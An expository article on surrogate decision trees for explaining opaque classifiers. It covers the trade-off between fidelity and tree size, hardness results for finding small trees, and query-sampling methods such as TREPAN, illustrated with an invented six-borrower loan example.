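# Surrogate decision trees for explaining opaque classifiers: fidelity against size

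## What a surrogate tree is and what it trades

A surrogate decision tree is a readable flowchart of simple tests that an analyst fits to the outputs of a model nobody can follow by reading it. The tree then serves as an explanation of that model. Unreadable models help to assess credit risk, predict whether a disease will recur and decide who stays in custody, as Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) note in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, so it is easy to see why people want them explained. A larger tree agrees with the model on more inputs but is harder to follow, and at some point it no longer explains anything.

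### Readable and unreadable classifiers

A classifier takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". It learns to do this from training data, which consists of past cases whose classes are known.

A decision tree is one of the most legible classifiers. It begins with a split, which is a test on a feature, such as whether an applicant's income is below 40,000 dollars. The result sends the case down a branch to either another split or a leaf, an endpoint that carries a class. The tests between the top of the tree and a leaf make up a path. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that each path amounts to an if-then rule, with the tests joined by "and" in the if-part and the leaf's class as the conclusion. Every case ends in exactly one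 leaf, so the rules never conflict or leave a case out. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path, and its size is the number of its leaves, though some studies measure size by depth or by the number of internal nodes (the splits). With two-way splits, a tree of depth 2 has at most 4 leaves, while a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024.

Single trees are mediocre predictors. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, compared them with random forests. A random forest consists of many trees, say 100, grown on the same data with some randomness in how each one chooses its splits. Each tree votes for a class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, a single tree got 12.4% of the test cases wrong and the forest 3.4%. On breast cancer data, the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%. Breiman gave single trees an A+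 for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Anyone can read one tree in a forest, but it is hard to follow how a hundred of them together produce a prediction.

Boosted ensembles have the same problem. They also combine many trees, but build them one after another, fitting each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network has no tests to read. It passes numbers through layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. It has an enormous number of weights, and Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that these don't correspond to anything in the real world that a reader could name. All of these models are opaque classifiers, and printing one out in full would describe it completely without explaining it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) conclude in *A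 Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a second, simpler model that approximates it.

### Six loans

Suppose a lender has a random forest that approves or refuses loans. An analyst runs the applications of six past borrowers through the forest. All six received loans under an older, more generous policy, so the lender knows how each loan ended, even where the forest's answer is "refuse". The numbers are invented.

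| Borrower | Income (thousands of dollars) | Debt as a share of income | Model's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 10% | refuse | repaid |
| B | 36 | 30% | refuse | defaulted |
| C | 47 | 15% | approve | repaid |
| D | 55 | 35% | approve | repaid |
| E | 63 | 50% | refuse | repaid |
| F | 78 | 20% | approve | repaid |

The first step of the recipe is to fill in the fourth column. Each input the analyst gives the model to record its output is called a query. In the second step, a tree-fitting program looks for splits that separate the "approve" rows from the "refuse" rows in that column, ignoring the last column. The best single split here is on income, at 40,000 dollars. The model refuses both borrowers below that line and approves three of the four above it, whereas any single split on debt leaves at least two borrowers on the wrong side. The third step is to read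 off the rule, which is to refuse if income is below 40,000 dollars and approve otherwise.

Very little of this is specific to surrogates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that existing programs for finding optimal trees can build a surrogate once the analyst replaces the true labels with the model's outputs. The method also does not require access to the forest's internals, which is why Guidotti and colleagues call the general approach reverse engineering.

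How good is the two-leaf tree? That depends on what one compares it with. Write $t(x_i)$ for the tree's answer on borrower $i$, $m(x_i)$ for the model's answer and $y_i$ for the right answer in hindsight ("approve" for a borrower who repaid, "refuse" for one who defaulted). Then, over $n$ borrowers,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t(x_i)=m(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t(x_i)=y_i],$$

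where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Fidelity is how often the tree gives the same output as the model on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often it is right about the world.

The tree matches the model on everyone except E, so its fidelity is five in six, or 83%. One can also compute fidelity for each leaf, as State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) do in *REASONX*, a tool for querying such trees. Here the "refuse" leaf matches the model in two cases out of two, but the "approve" leaf matches it in only three out of four, which is useful to anyone whose case ends there.

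Accuracy, unlike fidelity, is measured against whether the borrowers repaid. The model is right about four of the six. It wrongly rejects A and E, who both repaid. The tree also rejects A, as a surrogate should, because an auditor who wants to find out why the lender turns away people who would have repaid needs the explanation to reproduce the model's mistakes. The tree approves E, which is correct but disagrees with the model. The tree is therefore right about five of the six borrowers, one more than the model, but it fails to explain the model's decision on E.

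A second split fixes the failure. Among borrowers with incomes of 40,000 dollars or more, the larger tree predicts refusal for those whose debt exceeds 40% of income. It has three leaves and a fidelity of six in six, but its accuracy drops to four in six because it reproduces both of the model's errors.

Fidelity and accuracy can also differ on real data. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) fitted trees to neural networks trained on heart disease records. The trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%, while the networks were right on 84.5%. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that linear surrogates for networks that predict a number sometimes matched the network closely but predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. High fidelity is evidence about the model, whose advantage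 in prediction may come from the small part that the surrogate leaves out.

An analyst could instead fit a tree to the last column of the table. The result would be an alternative to the forest, perhaps good enough to replace it, but it would not describe how the forest behaves.

### All inputs, or only those near one case

Both trees so far are global surrogates, meant to hold for all the model's inputs. A local surrogate approximates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For borrower E, we can use a neighbourhood of E and the two borrowers with the nearest incomes, D and F. One split is enough for these three: refuse if debt exceeds 40% of income, otherwise approve. Like the first tree, this one has two leaves, but it agrees with the model on every row in its neighbourhood, including the row that the first tree got wrong. Its coverage, the share of inputs for which it is meant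 to hold, is only half the table. Outside that half, it approves A and B, which the model refuses, so its fidelity over all six rows is four in six.

So a local surrogate can be both small and faithful, but it leaves most of the model unexplained. A global one has to cover the whole model with the same few leaves, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that it may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently. The two-leaf global tree did this to E.

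The best-known local methods, LIME and SHAP, do not use trees. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs for them and fits a short list of weighted features to those outputs, with the copies closest to the input counting most. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, gives each feature a score for one prediction. The scores add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for that case. A LIME or SHAP explanation of E's refusal would show that debt pushed towards "refuse" and by how much, but it would not include the 40% threshold, which a tree would show.

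### The price of a leaf

The loan table is small enough to show the whole trade-off. A tree with one leaf gives everybody the same answer and matches the model on three of the six rows. A tree with two leaves matches it on five rows, and a tree with three leaves matches it on all six, so a fourth leaf can't improve fidelity. A fidelity–size curve shows the best fidelity reached at each size for one model and one set of inputs. Here, the values are 50%, 83% and 100% for one, two and three leaves.

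Splitting a leaf can never lower fidelity on the rows used for fitting, because each new leaf takes the majority answer of the rows that fall into it. On fresh inputs, an extra leaf may well lower fidelity. In either case, it adds a rule to read. With real models, the curve can also extend to much larger trees. Craven and Shavlik limited the number of splits in their method because, for some problems, a tree would have to be very large to describe a network closely.

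*Context-Adaptive Inference* writes the design goal as a sum to minimise, one term for how poorly the surrogate fits and one for how complex it is, with a weight λ on the second. For a tree this could be

$$\text{share of disagreements} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

In the loan example, the two-leaf tree scores 1/6 + 2λ and the three-leaf tree scores 3λ, so the third leaf is worth adding if λ is below 1/6. λ represents the burden each leaf places on the reader, and it is hard to set because no formula gives its value.

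In practice, people have mostly decided by convention how small a tree must be to be understood. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate* page, which describes a tool for the statistics language R, gives a default depth of 2, and so at most four leaves, "to improve interpretability". State and colleagues call decision trees intelligible "unless their size is large", but give no number. Guidotti and colleagues say that size only roughly approximates how well people understand a model, and that the literature they surveyed contained no real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand.

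### Who has to read it

How much an extra leaf or a disagreement with the model matters depends a good deal on the reader. One use of a surrogate is to check a model before anyone relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of such a check, using LIME rather than a tree. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A reader looking for this kind of defect wants a surrogate that covers the whole model, because the defect may lie in the few percent of inputs where a small tree disagrees with the model. Such a reader can also accept more leaves. Guidotti and colleagues note that domain experts may even prefer a larger model, and a decision without time pressure allows a fuller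 explanation.

Burkart and Huber remark that probably nobody asks for a detailed explanation of an approved loan, but that the reasons become interesting after a rejection. A rejected applicant follows only one path through the tree, so the length of that path and whether its answer matches the model's matter more to them than the total number of leaves. For borrower E, the two-leaf tree's path ends in "approve" although the model's answer was "refuse", so the tree's average fidelity of 83% doesn't help E.

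The third use is to satisfy a regulator. Burkart and Huber list the duty to explain why a customer was denied credit among the reasons for wanting explanations. The reasons a tree gives must meet a legal standard, and they could fail to meet it even if the tree is both faithful and small.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea dates from 1996, when two versions with different aims appeared. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN queries a trained neural network and grows a tree to match its predictions, and they reported both fidelity and accuracy. Breiman and Shang described "born-again trees", single trees built from data that a tree ensemble had generated. According to Vidal and colleagues, Breiman and Shang aimed for accuracy close to the ensemble's, and neither their method nor later tree-extraction methods guaranteed that the new tree would make the same decisions as the old model.

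## How small a faithful tree can be

Surrogate trees for two models that are equally easy to write down can need very different numbers of leaves. Some models have an exact tree with a dozen leaves, while others need more than a million, and a thousand-leaf tree predicts their outputs barely better than a coin flip.

### One curve, read in two directions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the question in general terms. Write $f$ for the model and $g$ for a simpler function meant to explain it. Rao measures the complexity of $g$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(g)$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes $g$. The error $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ comes in two versions. Expected error is the probability that $f$ and $g$ disagree on an input drawn from the query distribution, which is one minus fidelity. Worst-case error depends only on the single worst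 input, so for a classifier it is 0 if $g$ matches $f$ everywhere and 1 if it doesn't. Two quantities follow:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g), \qquad \kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g)\le k \text{ has } \mathcal{E}(f,g)\le\delta\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the least error reachable with complexity at most $k$, and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the least complexity needed for error at most $\delta$. Each function determines the other, since $\varepsilon_f(k)\le\delta$ exactly when $k\ge\kappa_f(\delta)$. Both inequalities mean that some explanation has complexity at most $k$ and error at most $\delta$.

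If we count leaves instead of bits, this is the fidelity–size curve. In the loan example, someone who can follow only two leaves has to accept disagreement of 1/6, while someone who will accept at most 10% needs three leaves.

### The complexity gap

Rao's complexity gap theorem shows that an explanation $g$ must disagree with the model $f$ on at least one input if its complexity $K(g)$ is below $K(f)$ by more than a fixed constant. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

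For worst-case error, then, the theorem is close to a restatement of the definition. It also guarantees less than it seems to, because $K(f)$ depends only on the model's answers. A network with a million weights may have learned only the rule "refuse if income is below 40,000 dollars", which a two-leaf tree matches perfectly.

Rao extends the result to expected error, with a lemma that any explanation simpler than the model has an expected error above zero. With finitely many possible inputs, the lemma holds if the query distribution gives every input some weight, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a lender's model applies the 40,000-dollar rule to incomes below a billion dollars and uses a long table of random entries for incomes above that. No applicant earns a billion dollars, so the two-leaf tree has a fidelity of 100% on any realistic set of applicants, although it is far simpler than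 the model.

The proof fails at this point. Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it wherever the distribution puts weight, and argues that the simpler model plus a list of corrections would describe the original in fewer than $K(f)$ bits. But Rao doesn't count the length of the list, which here is as long as the table of random entries.

Even where the lemma holds, the disagreement may amount to one input in a billion. Rao gives a case where it is large, a random function of $n$ yes/no features whose $2^n$ answers are independent coin flips. Rao's counting argument shows that, almost certainly, every explanation of such a function is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs if its program is no longer than about $0.18\times 2^n$ bits, or roughly 189,000 bits for 20 features. Rao claims the same for programs of nearly $2^n$ bits, but this is incorrect, because a program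 that stores three quarters of the answers and guesses the more common answer for the rest is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. Almost all functions therefore resist all short explanations. Trained classifiers are much more regular than coin flips, however, and the theorem doesn't show how far a particular one can be simplified.

### Short programs with large trees

A decision tree is a kind of program, and Rao estimates that one with $T$ nodes takes on the order of $T\log T$ bits to write down. Any model with a small tree therefore has a short program. A short program doesn't guarantee a small tree, though, and two models that each fit on one line need very large trees.

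The first has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and approves when $x_1+x_2\ge 1$. Its boundary is a diagonal across the unit square. Each split in an ordinary tree tests one feature, so the tree can only cut the square into upright rectangles and has to imitate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose the inputs are uniform, meaning that every point of the square is equally likely. Slice the $x_1$ axis into $k$ equal strips and split each strip once on $x_2$, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This makes $L=2k$ leaves. In each strip the tree is wrong on two small triangles, each with an area of $1/(8k^2)$, so the total disagreement is

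$$k\cdot 2\cdot\frac{1}{8k^2}=\frac{1}{4k}=\frac{1}{2L}.$$

No tree with $L$ leaves does better. If the diagonal crosses a leaf's rectangle over a horizontal distance $\ell$, it also drops by $\ell$, so the leaf misclassifies a triangle of area at least $\ell^2/2$ whichever class it predicts. The distances add up to 1 across all the leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The total error is therefore at least $L\cdot(1/L)^2/2$, which is again $1/(2L)$.

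The second model computes parity: it has $n$ yes/no features and approves when an odd number of them are yes. Changing any one feature flips the answer, so a leaf whose path skips any feature contains as many approvals as refusals. An exact tree must therefore test every feature on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves. Approximation hardly helps, because under uniform inputs a leaf whose path skips a feature is wrong half the time, and a leaf whose path tests every feature covers only one input in $2^n$.

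| Leaves | Best fidelity, diagonal boundary | Best fidelity, parity of 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 50.0% |
| 1,048,576 | over 99.9999% | 100% |

On the diagonal, halving the disagreement doubles the number of leaves, so a tree reaches 95% fidelity with ten leaves but needs fifty to reach 99%. For parity, no tree small enough for a person to read offers a good compromise between fidelity and size. Both results depend on the tests that the tree may use. A tree that could test $x_1+x_2$ directly would match the diagonal exactly with two leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points to decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin, as a compact way to express patterns like parity. A diagram for the parity of 20 features needs just 39 tests, because it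 only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

A faithful tree generally has to be larger when there are more features. Rao considers models whose numerical output changes by at most a constant $c$ per unit of distance between inputs. A tree that cuts each of $d$ features into equal intervals, and gives each resulting box the model's output at its centre, can keep the error below $\delta$ with about $(c\sqrt{d}/2\delta)^d$ boxes. For $c=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 64 boxes with two features and about a trillion with ten. These counts are enough for any such model, and many models need far fewer. One leaf exactly reproduces a model with a constant output, which satisfies the condition, so the lower bound on the error that Rao states for every model of this kind can't be right.

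### Turning a forest into one tree

A single tree can always reproduce the predictions of a tree ensemble exactly. One way to build it is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then label each final leaf with the majority vote. Its depth is at most the sum of the depths of the original trees. Vidal and colleagues devised a method that finds the smallest such tree.

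Their method starts by collecting every threshold that any tree in the forest uses. These thresholds cut the input space into boxes, which the paper calls cells, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere in a cell. For example, two thresholds on income and one on debt make six cells. The best tree for a block of cells consists of a first split and the best trees for the two smaller blocks on either side of it. The program therefore tries the possible first splits, solves the smaller blocks the same way, and stores each result so that it never solves a block twice. The six cells form only 18 blocks. But nine thresholds on each of 17 features would give $10^{17}$ cells, and the method is practical only because it can rule out most blocks without examining them.

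Vidal and colleagues applied it to forests of ten trees of depth at most three, on six data sets. The leaf counts below are averages over ten runs. Pruning started from exact trees of minimum depth, which had more leaves than the trees in the third column.

| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 (pulsar candidates) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
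| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds (wheat varieties) | 55.7 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 35.9 |

The forests are all about the same size, but the exact trees range from 12 leaves to 890, so a model's size is a poor predictor of its surrogate's size. On three data sets, the exact tree is smaller than the forest it replaces. The breast cancer tree has more leaves than the data set has patients (683), so at least 200 of its leaves describe how the forest would classify patients who aren't in the data.

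Pruning removes leaves of this kind. Vidal and colleagues deleted every split that had no training cases on one side. The average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, while average accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.3%. As in the lemma on expected error, a much simpler tree can match the model on every input that counts toward the error. A pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it may disagree elsewhere. The researchers reported the pruned trees' accuracy on fresh cases but not their fidelity. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned trees and the forests must have disagreed about some patients. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work from 2026 that similarly shrinks ensembles while guaranteeing identical predictions only on inputs that resemble the data.

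A forest of ten shallow trees is very small, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on average for the breast cancer data set, which has nine features, and under 20 seconds for the others. A faster version still matches the forest exactly but does not guarantee the fewest leaves. It produced about 20% more leaves on average and ran in under a minute on a data set with 50 features.

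### The cost of finding the smallest tree

Vidal and colleagues proved that their problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Such a method would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, such as deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard, although comparing two single trees is easy.

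Finding a small tree that only approximates the model can be NP-hard even when the analyst can query the model freely. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, considered a model that some tree with $s$ leaves reproduces exactly. They proved that it is NP-hard to find a tree with $s$ leaves that disagrees with the model on at most a small fixed share of inputs, under a distribution that may be awkward. The problem stays NP-hard when the analyst already has the model as a larger tree, so the difficulty lies in the search and not in a lack of access.

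Their proof encodes another hard problem, finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. It turns any network into a function that outputs "yes" only for inputs marking the two ends of a link. After some padding, the size of the smallest tree for this function determines the minimum number of points.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) showed in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that finding a tree remains NP-hard even if it may be larger than the minimum by any constant factor, though the permitted disagreement depends on the factor. The problem is much easier for uniform inputs, for which they cite a 2022 algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

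It matters whether an analyst can query the model or has only random examples of its answers. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that, if a cryptographic problem called learning with errors is hard to solve, no polynomial-time method can learn from random examples every function that has a tree with at most as many leaves as there are features. This holds even if the method may return something other than a tree. With queries, polynomial-time methods that may return something other than a tree have existed since the 1990s.

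Most programs grow a tree greedily from the top, picking the split that looks best at each step and never revising it, rather than searching for the smallest tree. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, studied how much larger the greedy tree can be. Their version always splits on the most influential feature, meaning the one most likely to change the model's answer when its value is flipped. They constructed models that a tree of $s$ leaves can represent exactly, but for which an exact greedy tree needs a number of leaves exponential in $s$. A greedy tree that only has to approximate the model can still need about $s^{\log s}$ leaves, which grows faster than any fixed power of $s$.

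Standard programs judge a split by how well it separates the classes, and this can fail on very simple models. For example, a tree needs only four leaves to compute the parity of two features out of $n$. But neither feature is informative without the other, so a program that scores features one at a time can't distinguish them from the irrelevant ones. Blanc and colleagues note that such a program may grow a tree with on the order of $2^n$ leaves before it beats guessing. Scoring features by influence would identify the right two immediately, and an analyst can measure influence by querying the model.

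Surrogates seldom match their models exactly, so the most relevant result for them concerns approximate matches. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) describes models that some tree with $s$ leaves matches on 99% of inputs, but for which any greedy method of the usual kind needs roughly $s^{\log s}$ leaves to match even 51%. A greedy method's failure to find a good small tree is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

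Blanc and colleagues also proved that, for uniform inputs, the greedy tree can't be much worse than in their bad examples. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extended this kind of guarantee to any distribution with independent features. It doesn't cover lending data, because income and debt are not independent. The bound is also far too loose to plan with. If a balanced tree with eight leaves matches the classifier exactly, the bound on the greedy tree is about $4\times 10^{15}$ leaves for 95% fidelity, more than a complete tree on 51 yes/no features would have.

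### A short reason for one decision

Explaining one decision requires only one path through the tree, and even a tree with a million leaves, if it is binary and balanced, has at most 20 tests on any path.

A sufficient reason, or certificate, for a decision is a set of the case's features that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) calls this perhaps the simplest notion of an explanation, and observes that a smaller set covers more inputs and so explains more generally. For example, a lender's model might refuse anyone with a fraud flag and decide everybody else by the parity of 20 other features. An exact tree for this model needs over a million leaves, but the fraud flag alone fully explains each flagged applicant's refusal. Each unflagged applicant's decision depends on all 20 of the other features.

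*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a method for models whose surrogate tree would be too large to build. The method grows only the path that one case would follow. At each step, it queries the model to find the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's predictions most stable under random changes to the other features. It then fixes that feature at the case's own value and repeats. To test the resulting explanation, it samples inputs that share the fixed values and checks how often the model's prediction changes. Because the same procedure would generate every other path, the explanations for different cases all come from one consistent tree, even though the full tree is never built.

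The method relies on a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that if a model's decisions have short certificates on average, some shallow tree approximates the model well. Shallow trees can still be very wide, so the reasons can be short even when the tree is huge. Blanc and colleagues contrast their method with anchors, an earlier technique from Ribeiro and colleagues that adds whichever feature most improves reliability. When a model computes the parity of two features, no single feature improves reliability, so the technique may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the right pair.

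Explanations can be much smaller if they allow a few exceptions. In some models, one feature determines the answer for 99% of the inputs that share it, while a reason without exceptions would have to list every feature. Rao claims more broadly that the complexity of local explanations grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. This holds when the neighbourhood is so small that one constant answer is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof includes the bits needed to locate a sub-region but omits those needed to store each sub-region's answer.

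The guarantee from Blanc and colleagues covers most but not all cases, and it assumes yes/no features and uniform inputs. Assuming uniform inputs is a problem for a lender, because a reason that holds for 99% of random combinations of features may hold less often among real applicants, whose features occur in far fewer combinations.

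## Choosing the queries and growing the tree

An analyst fitting a surrogate tree has to choose which inputs to query and how to pick the splits. These choices are connected because each split divides the inputs that reach it, so a growing tree soon runs out of examples.

### Running out of examples

The standard greedy program is CART (classification and regression trees), from 1984. It tries every feature and threshold at the top of the tree and keeps the split that leaves the two sides purest, meaning that most inputs on each side have the same class. Then it repeats the search on each side, using only the inputs that landed there.

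With balanced splits, the number of inputs per node halves at every level. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted trees to a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, with 404 patients in the training data. After six balanced splits, about six patients remain in each node. If the features were coin flips, each would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating six patients perfectly, so about 12 of the 384 would look like ideal tests by chance.

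Someone who predicts real outcomes has to accept this, because new outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. A surrogate's labels come from the model, which can classify as many inputs as the analyst wants to generate.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, the 1996 method from Craven and Shavlik, queries the network so that every node has enough examples for choosing a split. It first replaces the labels of the training records with the network's answers. If fewer than a set minimum of these records reach a node, it generates new inputs to make up the difference and runs them through the network before choosing the split. The minimum was 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. Their heart disease data covered 303 patients, with about 273 used for training in each run, so even the first split relied on more than 700 queries. After three balanced splits, a node would have about 34 patients and 966 queries.

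Each query has to pass every test on the path to its node. TREPAN picks a random value for each feature separately, following that feature's distribution in the training data and staying within the limits that the path sets.

Ordinary programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN grows the tree best-first, which means that it always splits the leaf $N$ with the highest score

$$\text{reach}(N)\times(1-\text{fidelity}(N)),$$

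where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity counts only those inputs. In the two-leaf loan tree, the "refuse" leaf has perfect fidelity and scores 0. The "approve" leaf receives four of the six borrowers and is wrong about one of them, so it scores 4/6 × 1/4, or 1/6, and TREPAN would split it next. Added up over all leaves, the scores equal the tree's total disagreement with the model.

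The order in which nodes are split matters because Craven and Shavlik capped the tree at 15 splits. It would make little difference if the tree could grow until every leaf was pure. Best-first growth also produces a series of nested trees, each with one more split than the last, so an analyst can read an approximate fidelity–size curve from a single run.

TREPAN keeps a node as a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach that node. If all the answers so far agree, 50 to 60 are enough.

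TREPAN also uses m-of-n splits, which list n conditions and send an input one way if at least m of them hold. A lender's tree might refuse anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: an income below 40,000 dollars, debt above 40% of income, and less than a year in the current job. TREPAN finds the best single-condition test first, then adds conditions, sometimes raising m too, as long as the split improves. One m-of-n split can replace many single-condition splits. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs 6 leaves to express a two-of-three rule exactly, 20 for three of five, and 462 for five of ten.

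TREPAN doesn't allow the same feature in more than one of these splits along a path. Otherwise, finding an input to query at the end of the path might require solving a hard logical problem.

In one test, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to explain a network that recognised stretches of DNA that code for proteins. TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits and matched the network on 92.4% of test cases. Trees that a standard program fitted to the true classes averaged 155 splits. If each condition inside an m-of-n split is counted separately, the averages are 36 and 155. Fidelity was 95.9% on congressional voting records but only 85.7% on another DNA task, where the tree matched the true class slightly more often (87.6%) than it matched the network.

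The two rival programs learned from true outcomes rather than the network's labels. One of them, ID2-of-3, used m-of-n splits as TREPAN does, but its trees were less accurate than TREPAN's on all four tasks, so the splits alone don't explain TREPAN's advantage. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra queries from that of the network's labels.

In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence on m-of-n splits. They fitted TREPAN trees of at most ten nodes to a forest of 200 trees that used 134 economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would fall. Fidelity was 74% with ordinary splits, 72% when a split could combine up to three conditions and 71% with up to five. The standard deviations were between 4 and 7 points, so the richer splits brought no visible gain. Renard and colleagues also point out that it is hard to keep all the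 possible combinations of conditions in mind, and harder still to picture what it means for such a test to fail.

### Born-again trees and rejection sampling

Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, also from 1996, learn from generated inputs too, but they supply deep nodes wastefully. They use rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fail a test on the path to the node. Bastani and colleagues explain that this yields few new examples at the deeper levels of the tree.

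After $d$ balanced splits, only one draw in $2^d$ reaches a given node. To collect 1,000 inputs there, the analyst needs 32,000 draws at depth 5, about a million at depth 10 and about a billion at depth 20. Paths through rare features need more draws at the same depth. If a path requires two unrelated diagnoses that each occur in 1% of patients, it takes ten million draws to find 1,000 suitable inputs. Each draw takes little computation, so the analyst can grow a deeper tree by making many more of them, but each extra level doubles the number needed.

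### Sampling inside a node's box

Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by drawing inputs that already satisfy the tests on a path. These tests confine each feature $x_i$ to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$ (either end may be infinite), and together the intervals form a box. The method requires a distribution that can be sampled directly within any such box.

For this it uses a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the training records. Each of the $K$ components is a cloud of points with a bell-shaped spread around its own centre. Component $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$, and for each feature a mean and a standard deviation. Within a component the features vary independently, which makes the probability of landing in a box a simple product. The share of queries that should come from component $j$ is therefore proportional to

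$$\phi_j\prod_i p_{ji},$$

where $p_{ji}$ is the probability that the component's bell curve for feature $i$ gives a value between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The program picks a component with these new weights, then draws each feature from that component's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the box.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of applicants belong to a component with a mean income of 35,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 10,000. The other 30% belong to a component with a mean of 80,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. If a node requires an income above 60,000, the probability of meeting that condition is 0.006 for the poorer component and 0.841 for the richer one. After reweighting, 98% of the queries come from the richer component. Every draw is usable, whereas rejection sampling would discard about three quarters of its draws.

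The method scores splits by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the model's answers are. For a set of conditions $C$,

$$H(f,C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\cdot\Pr[C],$$

where $f$ is the model and $y$ runs over the classes. The bracket is 0 if all inputs in the box get the same answer and 1/2 if two classes are equally common. The gain from splitting node $N$, with path conditions $C_N$, on feature $i$ at threshold $t$ is

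$$G(i,t)=H(f,C_N)-\big(H(f,L)+H(f,R)\big),$$

where $L$ adds the test $x_i\le t$ to the path conditions and $R$ adds $x_i>t$.

In the loan table, the impurity before any split is 1/2. A split at 40,000 dollars leaves a weighted impurity of 0 on the low side and 3/8 × 4/6 = 1/4 on the high side, for a gain of 1/4. The best split on debt gains only 1/10.

The program starts with a single leaf. At each step it draws $n$ new inputs inside each leaf's box, estimates the gains, and splits the leaf whose best split gains the most. This rule ranks leaves by how much a split would gain, whereas TREPAN's score depends on how much disagreement a leaf contains, even if no available split would reduce it. Neither rule maximises fidelity directly. For example, splitting a leaf with 90% approvals into halves with 100% and 80% lowers the impurity, but both halves still predict "approve", so the tree's predictions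 don't change.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, their tree converges to the exact greedy tree, which the same procedure would grow with unlimited queries. For any tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite $n$ is enough for the two trees to agree on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that no two splits tie for the highest gain and that the input distribution has a smooth, bounded density on a bounded region, which requires cutting off the Gaussians' tails. The trees converge because the estimated thresholds approach the exact ones, so fewer and fewer inputs end up in the wrong leaf.

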